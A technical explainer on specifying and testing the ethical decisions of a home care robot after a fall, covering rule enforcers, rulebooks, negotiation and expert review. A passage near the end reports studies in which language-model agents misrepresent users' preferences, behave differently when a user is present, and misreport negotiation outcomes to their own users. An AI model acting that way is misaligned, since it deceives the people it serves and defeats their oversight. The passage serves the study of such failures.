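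Winfield calls his robot "minimally ethical" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. The method also works only if the robot senses the world well enough to set up its model correctly. For example, the simulation will omit an injury that the robot cannot detect.

In a later version by Paul Bremner, Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield, the simulation is part of a separate ethical layer above the robot's controller. A simulation module predicts the result of each possible behaviour, and an ethical decision module compares the results and sends the most ethical behaviour to the controller. A planner module proposes new behaviours when they are needed, so the robot can intervene on its own initiative. An "ethical black box" connected to the layer keeps a record.

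Engineers can check this layer because its decision-making follows the belief-desire-intention model. A model checker, which exhaustively explores a system's possible behaviours, can examine what the layer decides for every combination of beliefs. If a decision depends only on whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path, there are four combinations to examine. In related work on the hole scenario, Dennis and her co-authors showed that the human does not fall in, provided that the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger. They also used a second tool to calculate the probability of a fall. The proof covers the robot's decision, but engineers still have to test on the real robot whether its beliefs are right and the path exists.

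People may also react to what the machine does. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an invented example of a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. If the car keeps its speed, the chance that someone steps into the road is 0.1%. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. The example measures the severity of a collision by the square of the car's speed at impact, which slowing reduces from 225 to 175. But the expected severity rises from 0.001 × 225 = 0.225 to 0.01 × 175 = 1.75. A program that assumed pedestrians would ignore the car would wrongly calculate that slowing lowers the expected severity. Similarly, the fall robot's prediction for "call a nurse" should allow for the possibility that the woman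 hears the robot dialling and hurts herself trying to get up and stop it.

A failure of this function shows up as a gap between what the robot predicted and what happened, so the robot should record both. But it can observe only the outcome of the action it took. If it calls a nurse and the woman turns out to be unhurt, nobody learns what would have happened if it had waited. The sample test uses simulated falls for this reason, so its reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is. In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics in laboratory settings.

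### Checking actions against rules

Dennis defines an ethical reasoner as a function that takes a situation, an "ethical encoding" (the rules or the values attached to outcomes) and a set of actions, and returns the actions it recommends or allows. Stakeholders can then validate the encoding while engineers verify the mechanism, but the two can still work badly together. In one of her examples, a smart home would not evacuate its occupants in a fire. Its encoding gives 10 points for people being safe, −1 for people leaving the house, and −1 for having the lights on, so evacuation scores at least 8. But the home also follows the principle of double effect, which forbids intending any bad consequence. Leaving the house counts as a bad consequence because its score is negative, and it is intended as the means of making people safe, so the principle forbids evacuation. To catch such errors, she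 suggests checking that the system always respects legal constraints and overriding safety concerns, and going through specific scenarios.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' approach, SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer sits around the software of their rehabilitation robot. When a condition such as "the user is not exercising" changes, the enforcer runs one step of an executable model of the rules, which returns any obligations that now apply. The robot's behaviour manager, which plans and assigns its work, receives these obligations as tasks, which override those already planned. Before the robot switches tasks, it has to reach a stable state in which it can do so safely. For example, if it is carrying a tray, it may have to put the tray down first.

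The researchers ran 750 test cases with random conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected obligation in all of them. The obligation arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and within 93 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Running the rule model took only 1.68 milliseconds of that average. This time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses. A delay of that length hardly matters after a fall, and the rehabilitation robot has only about 23 clauses.

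The researchers fed the conditions to the software directly instead of using sensors, so the tests show only that the enforcer applies the rules correctly when its information is correct. They would not have revealed errors such as a misheard refusal, or delays such as the time the robot needs to put down a tray. The researchers demonstrated one representative rule on the humanoid robot, and that prototype does not yet implement time limits. This is a serious gap for the fall robot, because nearly all its rules have deadlines.

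Which answer is correct also depends on how the rule's exceptions combine. In SLEEC@run.time, a later exception applies only if all the earlier ones also hold. The last of the three exceptions to the robot's training rule therefore suspends the session and alerts a nurse only if the patient has physical problems, has done too few repetitions and has already been encouraged by the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary software to deal with severe problems.

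In the language of Getir Yaman and colleagues, by contrast, an exception can apply even if the ones before it do not. The repaired fall rule would therefore change meaning if an engineer moved it to SLEEC@run.time without rewriting it. An unconscious woman has not refused anything, so the exception for emergency signs would not apply there, and the robot would message her daughter instead of calling an ambulance. Tests based on the same reading of the rule would all pass. For this reason, someone other than the programmer writes down the expected result for every combination in the sample test.

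De Sanctis and colleagues treat the system as being in an "ethics-respectful" state when no rule applies, on the assumption that the rules are complete. If the rules overlook a situation, the robot's log will look the same as when nothing is wrong. This makes a missing rule harder to notice than a violation, which usually leaves evidence in the log.

### Choosing when every option breaks some rule

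Designers often divide a system's goals into hard constraints, which it must satisfy, and soft ones, which it may trade off. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn points out in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that this division gives no guidance when the system cannot satisfy a hard constraint. For example, a car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into oncoming traffic still has to choose an action.

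One way to specify how a system chooses between plans is to rank the ethical concerns they might violate. In an example from Dennis, an unmanned aircraft compares two plans by finding the most serious concern that each violates and the other doesn't, and prefers the plan whose concern is less serious. If the concerns are equally serious, it chooses the plan with fewer violations. The aircraft turns left, damaging itself and airport equipment, rather than turn right and risk hitting people or continue and risk colliding with a manned aircraft. This method accounts for which concerns a plan violates and how many, but not how badly it violates them.

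Rulebooks also account for the degree to which a rule is violated. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them for self-driving cars at nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli developed the framework further in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks* (*IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, February 2026).

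A rule in this framework gives each outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies fully and higher the worse the violation. For collisions, the score could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will at least slow down. No outcome is ruled out altogether. Two rules can be related in three ways:

- One rule ranks above the other, as avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly.
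- The rules have equal rank. The car's duties to stay within the drivable area and to respect the direction of its lane might be an example.
- The rules are incomparable, because nobody has decided how they relate or wants to. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

∀ rule r with r(x) > r(y), ∃ rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

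In words, wherever x does worse than y on a rule, x must do better on some more important rule. This definition alone does not rank two options when each does better on one of two equal or incomparable rules. But Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge equal rules into one, for instance by a weighted sum, so that the options can be ranked.

A rulebook can start incomplete. Slutsky suggests that the law could fix the top priorities and manufacturers could add others consistent with the law. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the very bottom preserves all existing strict preferences. For the fall robot, lawmakers could fix the hard ethics at the top, and the household could order the soft ethics below. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (2021) argues that a rulebook can serve as a functional description of a car's path planning, since nobody can define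 the correct sequence of control actions for every possible situation.

### Weighted sums and rankings in the fall

Suppose the robot has three options after the woman refuses help, with these invented violation scores. The last two columns total the scores, first with equal weights and then with a weight of 5 on risk to life. Lower scores are better.

| Option | Risk to life | Overriding her refusal | Disclosure | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weight 5 on life |
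|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Call a nurse | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Call the daughter | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If the weight on life is w and the other weights stay at 1, waiting scores 0.3w and calling a nurse scores 0.1w + 0.7. Waiting is better when 0.3w < 0.1w + 0.7, or w < 3.5. The robot would therefore respect the refusal at a weight of 3 and override it at 4, but hardly anyone in the household could say which of the two weights reflects their values. Wongpiromsarn also objects that a single total makes it hard to see why a robot chose as it did.

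A strict ranking that puts life first rules out waiting. The two calls tie on risk to life and on overriding the refusal, so the robot chooses between them based on disclosure and calls the nurse. It would make the same choice if disclosure ranked above the refusal.

Suppose the household cannot say whether life or the refusal matters more, so it makes those two rules incomparable and ranks disclosure below both. Calling the nurse still ranks above calling the daughter, because the two calls differ only in disclosure. But waiting is better on the refusal and calling the nurse is better on life, so neither ranks above the other. The rulebook leaves both waiting and calling the nurse as acceptable choices, and someone has to add a priority or decide in the particular case.

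*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) constructs a weighted sum that agrees with a strict ranking for any two options once the weights on the more important rules are large enough, but how large they must be depends on the options. In the table, any weight above 3.5 on life gives the same choice as the ranking. Suppose the robot can also call an ambulance, with scores of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8. The ranking now selects the ambulance, but the weighted sum still selects the nurse until the weight on life exceeds 12. If an engineer had set the weight to 5 and later added the ambulance, the robot would no longer put life first.

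A ranking also requires less of the scores, which only have to put the options in the right order on each rule. The weighted sum assumes that scores on different rules, such as 0.3 on risk to life and 0.5 on overriding a refusal, are amounts on a common scale.

### When a trivial difference decides

A strict ranking can let a tiny difference in risk override everything else. Suppose the woman seems well, and the risk to life is 0.101 if the robot waits and 0.100 if it calls the nurse. Under the ranking, the robot still calls. A lower rule only matters when the higher ones tie, and estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so her refusal would almost never affect the choice.

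Wongpiromsarn deals with this by giving each rule a threshold γ and scoring only the risk above it. If ρ(a) is the estimated risk of action a, the rule's score becomes

r(a) = max(ρ(a) − γ, 0)

With a threshold of 0.15, risks of 0.101 and 0.100 both score zero. The two options then tie on the rule about life, so the robot follows the refusal and waits. With the scores in the table, waiting still scores 0.15 and calling the nurse scores zero, so the robot calls the nurse.

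This is only a partial answer. Above the threshold, a difference between 0.301 and 0.300 still decides, and below it the robot ignores even the difference between 0 and 0.14. It may seem better to treat any two risks within 0.05 of each other as equal, but this can make the robot's preferences go round in a circle:

| Option | Risk to life | Overriding her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 |
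| B | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.18 | 0 |

B beats A because the risks of A and B count as equal and B overrides the refusal less. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's risk is 0.08 lower, which is too large a difference to count as equal, so whichever option the robot picks, another beats it. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed thresholds never produce such cycles.

Someone still has to choose the threshold. In her car example, a car that may accept a 0.1% chance of a collision keeps its speed. With a stricter limit, it brakes hard or moves sideways, depending on how far it may leave its lane. She concludes that no choice is best in every case, because the best one depends on how people measure risk and how much they accept. For the fall robot, the threshold on life determines how much danger the woman may accept to have her refusal respected. The woman and her doctor should probably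 set it within legal limits, and an engineer shouldn't hide it in a settings file.

The sample test will show an implementation fault that makes the robot's choice change with the order of the options. If the robot consistently makes a choice that nurses and users reject, the priorities, scores or thresholds are more likely to be wrong, and the robot can still pass the test.

### Language models as judges

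A team could use a language model to judge the situation instead of writing rules and scores. Recent work includes methods and warnings, but little that would let the team predict how well the model would work after a fall.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which draws on science fiction to improve robots' behaviour, prompts a language model to judge which of two rules for robots is more important to follow, whether one already covers the other, and whether a rule has ethical problems. It also prompts the model to make a rule more ethical. The model has to answer according to how humans would expect a robot to behave, which may differ from what would be right.

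When the model ranks two rules, it must output "A" or "B", so it cannot mark them as equal or incomparable. Its rankings can also form a cycle, with one rule above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. An engineer building a rulebook this way would have to allow "equal" and "incomparable" as answers and check the rankings for cycles.

GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (April 2026) reports on a *Science Robotics* paper in which researchers from Penn Engineering, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford warn that efforts to align AI with human values are falling dangerously short in robots. They call for more thorough frameworks to keep these robots from harming people. A team can take this warning as a reason for caution, but it still has to measure how often its own model misjudges a refusal.

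The team could adapt a test that Anderson and Anderson used for GenEth, an earlier system that was not a language model. Five ethicists said whether they agreed with GenEth's decisions, and Winfield and colleagues report agreement of between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain. The most contested domain concerned whether a care worker or robot should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind. The fall robot faces a similar choice, so the team should expect its reviewers to disagree there too.

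Most of the requirements in the first table also apply to a robot that uses a language model. The tests for recognition and prediction compare the robot's outputs with nurses' labels or with outcomes, so they don't depend on how the robot works inside. The rule check also still applies if it stays in separate software. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their enforcer to work with any underlying system, including one that learns, and Wongpiromsarn's method can compare options generated by machine learning. The model could then propose actions and estimate risks, while ordinary code applied the rules and priorities.

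If the model applies the rules, the team can no longer test every combination of conditions, because the model's input is open-ended language. Running each test once is also not enough, because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary, as happened to Yamani and colleagues. The team could run each of the 50 dilemmas twenty times, varying the wording and reordering the options, and set a limit on how often the answer may change. It would need to repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

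## Specifying negotiation, handover to a human and explanation

If the household cannot say whether the woman's life or her refusal matters more, a ranking of rules leaves the robot with two acceptable choices after the fall, waiting and calling a nurse. To choose between them, the robot has to learn more about what the woman wants, settle her disagreement with her daughter, or pass the decision to a person. In each case, people will want an explanation afterwards. These functions extend F3 (storing a refusal), F10 (protecting the settings), F12 (explaining a decision) and F13 (passing on a decision) from the fall robot's list. The figures in the sample requirements are again invented.

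### Preferences that change while the robot runs

In their paper on runtime ethics, Autili and colleagues argue that designers should treat ethical preferences as requirements that the system collects and revises while it runs, within the limits of hard ethics. They argue that fixed priorities are not enough, partly because preferences vary and because several solutions to the same conflict may be defensible.

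They call the underlying problem "ethical uncertainty". Designers can observe little of what people expect before the system is in use, those expectations depend on circumstances, and people can interpret the same expectation differently. Ordinary uncertainty about requirements often comes from an incomplete or changing specification, but ethical uncertainty can remain even after someone has stated a requirement explicitly. If the woman clearly says "don't call anyone", she could still mean "not my daughter", "no ambulance either" or "not until I've tried to get up".

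The argument is plausible, but its only illustration is an imagined drone, and the paper has no data on how often people's preferences change. It also doesn't specify where the preferences come from. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) suggest that users can state preferences when they register, or the robot can start from defaults and adapt them, or it can learn from feedback. Asking the woman seems the most respectful, but few people know in advance what they will want when they are lying on the floor. Defaults spare her the questions, but they are someone else's choices. Feedback is easy to misread. If she says nothing after the robot has rung her daughter, the robot might store her silence as approval when she was only tired of arguing.

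A sample requirement could be: "The robot shall change a stored preference only after the woman, or someone she has named, confirms the new wording. If the law prevents it from following the preference, it shall tell her so at once." The second sentence is needed because a care provider may not be able to promise that the robot will never call an ambulance, and she should learn this before she falls.

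To test it, actors could make 60 remarks or requests about preferences. Twenty are changes the woman requests, including five that conflict with the law. Twenty are changes the daughter requests without permission, and twenty are passing remarks such as "I suppose she'd want to know". The robot passes if it accepts only the woman's fifteen lawful changes and explains why it cannot accept the other five.

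An outdated preference is easy to notice because the woman has to keep correcting the robot. Tampering is harder to notice because the robot's behaviour will match its stored preferences. The robot should therefore record who confirmed each preference and when, and read the preferences back to her every few months.

### How RobEthiChor reaches an agreement

Stored preferences don't help much when two people's preferences conflict. In ethics-based negotiation, systems or people with different ethical preferences follow a procedure to reach an agreed action. Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025), in *RobEthiChor*, built such a procedure for robots that each serve one person. In their main example, two robots are taking passengers in wheelchairs through an airport, and both need a lift that holds one wheelchair. The procedure works as follows:

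1. Preferences: each passenger grades statements such as "give precedence to injured people", with separate grades for airports and hospitals.
2. Context: the robot collects facts such as the flight time, together with conditions that apply to its passenger, such as being elderly or injured. Passengers may withhold conditions.
3. Offers: one robot asks for the lift and discloses one of its passenger's conditions. If the other robot rejects the offer, it makes a counter-offer in the same way. Each new offer adds one condition, so the robots reveal no more than they need to.
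4. Acceptance: the robot that receives an offer compares the two passengers' conditions, using its own passenger's grades.
5. Failure to agree: if both robots run out of conditions, they apply a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

If g(c) is the grade that the receiving robot's passenger gives to condition c, the value of an offer is

U = Σ g(c) over the conditions in the offer − Σ g(c) over the receiver's own conditions

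and the robot accepts if U > 0. In the example, Alice has a leg injury and is anxious about flying, while Bob is elderly and late for his flight:

| Offer | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is elderly. | By Alice's grades, 2 for Bob and 4 for herself | Alice's robot rejects it. |
| Alice is injured. | By Bob's grades, his own claim is stronger | Bob's robot rejects it. |
| Bob is elderly and has an emergency. | By Alice's grades, 2 + 5 = 7 for Bob and 4 for herself | Alice's robot accepts it. |

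Alice therefore gives way because of her own values, and Bob's robot never sees her grades. Memon and colleagues describe the built-in rule for failed negotiations as resorting to hard ethics, but queueing is usually a convention, not a law. A team that uses such a rule should justify it separately.

### What the robot tests measured

Memon and colleagues tested the procedure on two real TurtleBot 4 robots in two scenarios, the airport lift and a narrow hospital corridor that the robots had to cross in opposite directions. They invented ten people and gave each one grades and conditions. In each scenario, the robots negotiated four times for each of the 45 possible pairs of people. They reached agreement in 140 of 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of 180 hospital runs (73.3%). A negotiation took 0.672 seconds on average and never more than 1.07 seconds.

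One researcher had worked out the expected result for every pair by hand, and a second had checked it independently. The robots' results all matched the expected ones, including the failures to agree. This is good evidence that the software applies the procedure correctly and fast enough for a lift or a corridor.

Matching the expected results does not show that the right person went first, because the researchers derived those results from the same invented profiles that the robots used, and no real passenger judged the outcomes. The agreement rate is also a poor measure of quality, because with more generous profiles the same software would agree more often without making better decisions.

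The outcome of a negotiation can depend on a single point in one person's grades. In one hospital pair, a pregnant athlete with a leg injury meets a retired teacher who is also injured. If their conditions are matched to the published grades in the obvious way, the grades the teacher assigned give her 14 points and him 13, so his robot lets her go first. Her pregnancy counts twice, as pregnancy (3 points) and as prenatal care, which is a medical need (4 points). If he had graded pregnancy one point lower, the totals would have been equal and the robots would not have agreed.

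The acceptance rule can also make the result depend on which robot starts. Suppose an elderly passenger grades injured people 5 and elderly people 2, while an injured passenger grades injured people 2 and elderly people 5. Each robot would give way at once, since 5 − 2 = 3, so whichever makes the first offer gets the lift. The starting order never changed the result in the tests, but a team with different users should check this.

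### The mother and daughter as parties

RobEthiChor in its original form would not suit the case of the mother's fall. To negotiate with an app on the daughter's phone, the robot would have to disclose the mother's condition, and its first offer would reveal the fall.

Reichert and colleagues avoid this with "self-negotiation", in which one robot negotiates internally on behalf of two users. They developed it for service robots that a second person interrupts, for example when an elderly man asks the way to a pharmacy while the robot is guiding a woman and her child to a bathroom. The robot holds each person's data in a separate component, alternates between their points of view, and deletes data it no longer needs. In simulation with ten fictional users, it gave the result the researchers expected in all 90 cases. In separate timing tests, decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds.

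For the fall, the robot would have to decide whether to grant the daughter's request for information. Suppose the mother has given these grades:

| Condition | Whom it applies to | Mother's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Has refused help | Mother | 5 |
| Feels embarrassed | Mother | 1 |
| Is worried | Daughter | 4 |
| Helps with her mother's care | Daughter | 3 |

In her first offer, the daughter mentions only her worry. The offer scores 4 against the mother's 6, so the robot rejects it on the mother's behalf. The mother mentions her refusal in a counter-offer. Suppose the daughter grades her own conditions higher, so the robot rejects that offer too. In her second offer, the daughter adds that she helps with the care, which raises her total to 7. The robot now accepts for the mother and tells the daughter about the fall.

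The log will record an agreement based on the mother's own values, even though she gave refusals the highest grade and is on the floor asking the robot not to call anyone.

### Claims that should not be open to bargaining

One could object that a competent adult's refusal should not be part of this sum at all, because a refusal that enough smaller considerations can outweigh is only a request. RobEthiChor and self-negotiation both make it hard to keep a refusal from being outweighed, because they treat moral preferences as soft constraints and not as vetoes.

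The reply is that both systems negotiate only within the fixed limits of hard ethics. If the law protects the woman's refusal, the refusal is one of those limits and the robot can't negotiate over it. An enforcer like the one De Sanctis and colleagues built could check this first and remove any option the refusal rules out. This is a good answer wherever the law is clear.

However, the law may not cover a robot that a family bought for itself. Autili and colleagues also list the balance between individual autonomy and collective benefit among the choices that belong to soft ethics, so a designer could reasonably conclude that refusals are negotiable. To prevent this, the team can let people reserve certain decisions even where the law does not require it. These decisions would work like hard limits, although the team and the household set them.

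The daughter might then want to reserve a decision too, by requiring the robot always to tell her. A sensible criterion is that people may reserve only decisions about their own body, home and information, which would allow the mother's refusal but not the daughter's demand. The criterion would need an exception for refusals that endanger others, such as if the mother had left the gas on. It also doesn't establish that the mother is competent, which the robot cannot judge reliably.

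With the refusal removed, there is less to negotiate, though mother and daughter might still disagree about which stumbles belong in the weekly summary or how often the robot should check on the mother. Memon and colleagues argue that people may need automated negotiation, rather than simply talking to each other, because they may speak different languages, feel shy or be in separate vehicles. These reasons are unlikely to apply to a mother and daughter, so the fall robot can probably do without automated negotiation and store what the two of them have agreed in conversation.

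A team that still wants negotiation could write: "The robot shall negotiate only over matters that the law and reserved decisions leave open. If the parties do not agree within two seconds, it shall apply the fallback they approved." Testers could script 200 disputes, 50 of them about reserved decisions. The robot must make no offers in those 50. In the other 150, the result must match a list that the household and an outside reviewer have approved, and must be the same whichever party starts.

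A failed negotiation may become apparent when the mother or daughter reverses what the robot agreed on her behalf. But if a language model does the negotiating, it can misrepresent its user even when the outcome looks normal. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 bargaining games with eight models, with and without a simulated user whom the model could consult. Models presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of runs with a user present, compared with 2.92% without one. One user had described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the model told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Such misrepresentation had hardly any relation to the payout, so testers need to read the messages as well as the results. The percentages come from bargaining games, so they may not carry over to a care robot handling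 household disputes.

### Handing the decision to a person

Memon and colleagues mention handover only briefly. They adopt the idea of adjustable autonomy, in which a system can work with less autonomy and return control to its users, who might then settle the matter themselves. For a requirement, the team also has to specify when this happens, whom the robot asks, and what it does if nobody answers:

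| Situation | Whom the robot asks | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot tell whether the woman refused help, and sees no signs of injury. | The woman, with a simpler question, then a nurse | It treats her answer as a refusal and asks again after five minutes. |
| She clearly refuses, but some readings suggest an injury. | The nurse | It calls an ambulance. |
| She is well, but her preferences don't cover the question, such as whether a neighbour may come in. | The woman | It leaves things as they are. |

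The list leaves out the daughter, who would learn of the fall, and includes the nurse only if the woman has agreed. The defaults depend on which mistake the robot can still correct, so it waits if the woman seems unhurt and calls if there are signs of injury.

All these questions have to fit within the time the woman can safely wait. Suppose nurses advise that she should have help within 20 minutes if an injury seems possible, and an ambulance takes 12. That leaves eight minutes. If the robot spends two of them questioning the woman, the nurse has at most six to reply. Giving a second nurse another six minutes could make the ambulance arrive too late, even though the plan would look more careful.

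The nurse also needs enough information to decide, including the woman's words, the readings the robot has flagged as worrying, the options and the time left. The requirement should state when the handover ends, because a nurse who says "wait ten minutes" has made one decision and may not realise that the robot will wait for her to make the next one too.

A sample requirement might read, "If the robot cannot classify the woman's answer or the signs of injury with the agreed confidence, it shall ask the people on her list in order. If nobody has answered within eight minutes of the fall, it shall carry out the default for that situation." Testers could stage 60 falls, 20 clear and 40 unclear, and arrange for nobody to answer in half of the unclear ones. The robot should ask for help in all 40 unclear cases and at most two of the clear ones, and carry out the right default on time in all 20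 unanswered cases.

When a robot hands decisions over too often, the nurse may start approving every request within seconds or stop answering, and both will be visible in the log. Handovers that the robot should have made but didn't leave no request in the log, so someone has to review a sample of the decisions it made alone.

### What the robot records and whom it tells

Autili and colleagues want systems to record the preferences, constraints and contextual factors behind each ethical adaptation, so that regulators and others can inspect the adaptation later. RobEthiChor, which three of the same researchers helped to build, deletes the offers after each negotiation to protect confidentiality. Without them, an investigator cannot reconstruct the negotiation.

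For the fall, the log should contain what the robot sensed and how confident it was, what the woman said, and which versions of the software, rules and preferences were in force. It should also contain the options with their scores, any offers, each person the robot asked and the reply, and every message it sent. Few people should see all of this:

| Person | What the robot tells them | What it withholds |
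|---|---|---|
| The woman | What it did, what it understood her to say, and which preference or rule it followed, with the full record on request | Nothing about the fall |
| The daughter | That it shares health information only with her mother's consent | Whether there was a fall |
| An investigator with legal authority | The full record of the event | Unrelated days |

The robot has to give the daughter the same answer every day. If it normally said "no falls today" and mentioned consent only after a fall, its refusal to answer would reveal the fall. To test this, someone playing the daughter could question the robot about 40 days, half of them with falls, and guess which days had them. The robot passes if she gets no more than 25 right. She would get more than 25 right by pure guessing only about 4% of the time.

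Explanations also have to be true, and those written by a language model may not be. In Pan and colleagues' games, models misreported the negotiation to their own users in about 13% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 1.3% to 46%. Another language model identified these cases, so the figures are approximate. In one run, a model told its user it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

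The robot should therefore build its explanations from the log. A suitable requirement is that "every factual statement in an explanation shall correspond to a log entry." Testers could stage 100 decisions and compare each statement in the explanations with the log. They could also feed the logged inputs into a second copy of the decision software and check that it makes the same 100 choices. If it doesn't, the log is missing something that affected the decision, or the software behaves randomly. In use, the woman may notice a false explanation if she remembers the event differently, but she may have been too shaken to remember it well, so someone should repeat the comparison on real cases that she agrees to share.

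The log also conflicts with the woman's control over her own record. F9 lets her delete the record of a fall, and its test requires that the entry not reappear in any copy. If she deletes it and a doctor finds a broken hip two days later, nobody can check whether the robot missed the signs. The team could keep a sealed copy for a few months and tell her about it before she first uses the robot, but the robot would then fail the test for F9. A lawyer has to determine whether the copy is legal, and the team would have to either rewrite the test or accept that some failures will remain unexplained.

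## Running an expert panel to assess the requirements

The fall robot now has a list of thirteen functions with sample requirements and tests, but an engineer invented many of the details, such as the ten-second wait before the robot's first question. An expert panel can tell the team which details are wrong while they are still easy to change. The team should plan the panel carefully, because people asked for a general opinion of a long list tend to say it looks reasonable.

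### Deciding what the panel judges

The panel should judge each requirement's clarity, correctness and feasibility separately, because a requirement can be clear but wrong, or correct but impossible to implement. The table lists a suggested question for each quality.

| Quality | Question for the panel | Who can best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | According to this requirement, what should the robot do in the following case? | Everyone |
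| Correctness | Can you describe a fall in which it would be wrong to follow this requirement? | Nurses, older people, a lawyer |
| Necessity | What would go wrong if the robot could not do this? | Nurses, older people, relatives |
| Feasibility | Could a robot do this reliably in an ordinary home? | Roboticists |
| Completeness | What must the robot be able to do after a fall? | Everyone, before they see the list |

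The question about clarity tests whether panel members interpret a requirement the same way. Suppose F6 allows the robot to repeat its offer of help "after a reasonable time". If three members say the robot may ask again after five minutes and five say after an hour, the requirement is unclear, even if all eight would have called it clear.

A single overall score would hide the experts' different reasons for giving it. A roboticist might give F2 (telling a refusal from silence) a low score because microphones pick up speech poorly when someone is lying face down on a carpet. A nurse might give it the same score because she doubts that a refusal from someone in shock should count. A better microphone would address the roboticist's concern, but the team would have to change the requirement itself to address the nurse's.

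### Choosing the members and the form

The team should list the knowledge the panel needs before considering candidates. For the fall robot, a panel of eight might consist of two nurses who treat people after falls, a lawyer who knows health privacy, an ethicist, a roboticist, someone who cares for an elderly parent, and two older people who have lain on the floor after a fall. The last two count as experts because they know what it is like to answer questions in that position. No panel member should work for the manufacturer or have helped write the requirements.

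Purposive sampling means choosing people for what they know. Convenience sampling means choosing people who are easy to reach. They are often colleagues and may share the team's assumptions. A random sample is rarely possible because there is no register of experts on falls and robots. Whichever method the team uses, it should record how it found each member and how many people declined.

| Form | For | Against |
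|---|---|---|
| Individual interviews | The interviewer can follow up a surprising answer, and nobody else is listening. | They take many hours, and members cannot respond to each other's arguments. |
| Focus group | Members notice conflicts between their views and can work on them together. | Senior or talkative members may dominate. |
| Questionnaire | Everyone answers the same questions, and the team can count the answers. | The team may not notice that someone has misread a question, and reasons tend to be short. |
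| Delphi rounds | Members can change their minds without the pressure of a meeting. | The rounds take weeks, and some members drop out. |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panel members fill in a questionnaire alone, and an organiser sends everyone an anonymised summary of the ratings and reasons. Members then answer again, and the process usually ends after two or three rounds. A junior nurse can disagree with a professor more easily this way than in the stroke-care workshops, where subordinates spoke less than their leader. However, members may drift towards the majority simply because it is the majority. The team can guard against this by asking anyone who changes a rating which argument persuaded them, and by publishing the first-round ratings along with the final ones.

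For the fall robot, two Delphi rounds would suit most of the panel. The older members may find it tiring to rate thirteen functions on several qualities, so an interviewer could go through the same questions with them in person and fill in the form.

### Setting the threshold and asking again

The team should write down what counts as passing before it sees any ratings. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a threshold that its favourite requirements meet. For the panel of eight, a requirement could pass if at least seven members rate it as relevant and the team has answered every risk of serious harm that anyone has raised. The second condition protects a lone objector, such as a lawyer who is the only member to notice that a function is illegal. As with the nurses' vote on privacy, the panel cannot remove anything that the law requires.

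Members should give their ratings and reasons before any discussion. Suppose only five of the eight accept F7 in the first round. Both older members and one of the nurses object to the ten seconds. They explain that someone who has just fallen needs time to get her breath back, and may say "no" only to make the voice stop.

The team could then change F7 so that the robot tells her within ten seconds that it is there and, after thirty seconds or sooner if she speaks, asks whether she wants help. The second questionnaire shows the old and new wording side by side with the objections, and this time seven members accept the new wording. The roboticist, who accepted the old wording, objects to the new one because the robot might mistake the television for the woman's voice and ask too early. The team records this objection beside F7, links it to F2, and rewrites the acceptance test for F7 because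 it still contains the old time limit.

Only requirements that have changed need another round. The team should decide beforehand how many rounds to hold, because if it keeps asking until everyone agrees, some experts may agree only to end the process.

### Interviewing experts one at a time

Autili and colleagues interviewed experts in autonomous systems, digital ethics, trust and privacy about the requirements, and tried out their reference architecture on the scenarios with body sensors and an assistive robot. Using different methods was sensible because an expert can judge from a description whether a system ought to store people's ethical preferences, but working through a scenario is a better way to find out whether the planned components can do it. The experts' fields did not include nursing or care, although both scenarios were set in care.

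The abstract reports that the interviews "validated" the results, but it does not give the number of experts, how they were recruited, what they were asked, or what changed as a result. An engineer who wants to reuse the requirements needs these details, because "validated" could describe an informal conversation with two friendly colleagues or a year of Delphi rounds.

De Sanctis and colleagues describe their panel on the nine rules for the rehabilitation robot in much more detail. They wanted to know whether the rules, the ethical principles behind them and their labels (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural) were clear, complete, correct and in line with people's values. They recruited four academics by convenience sampling. All four worked in areas related to computer science, such as logic, formal verification and software engineering, and had published research on SLEEC rules.

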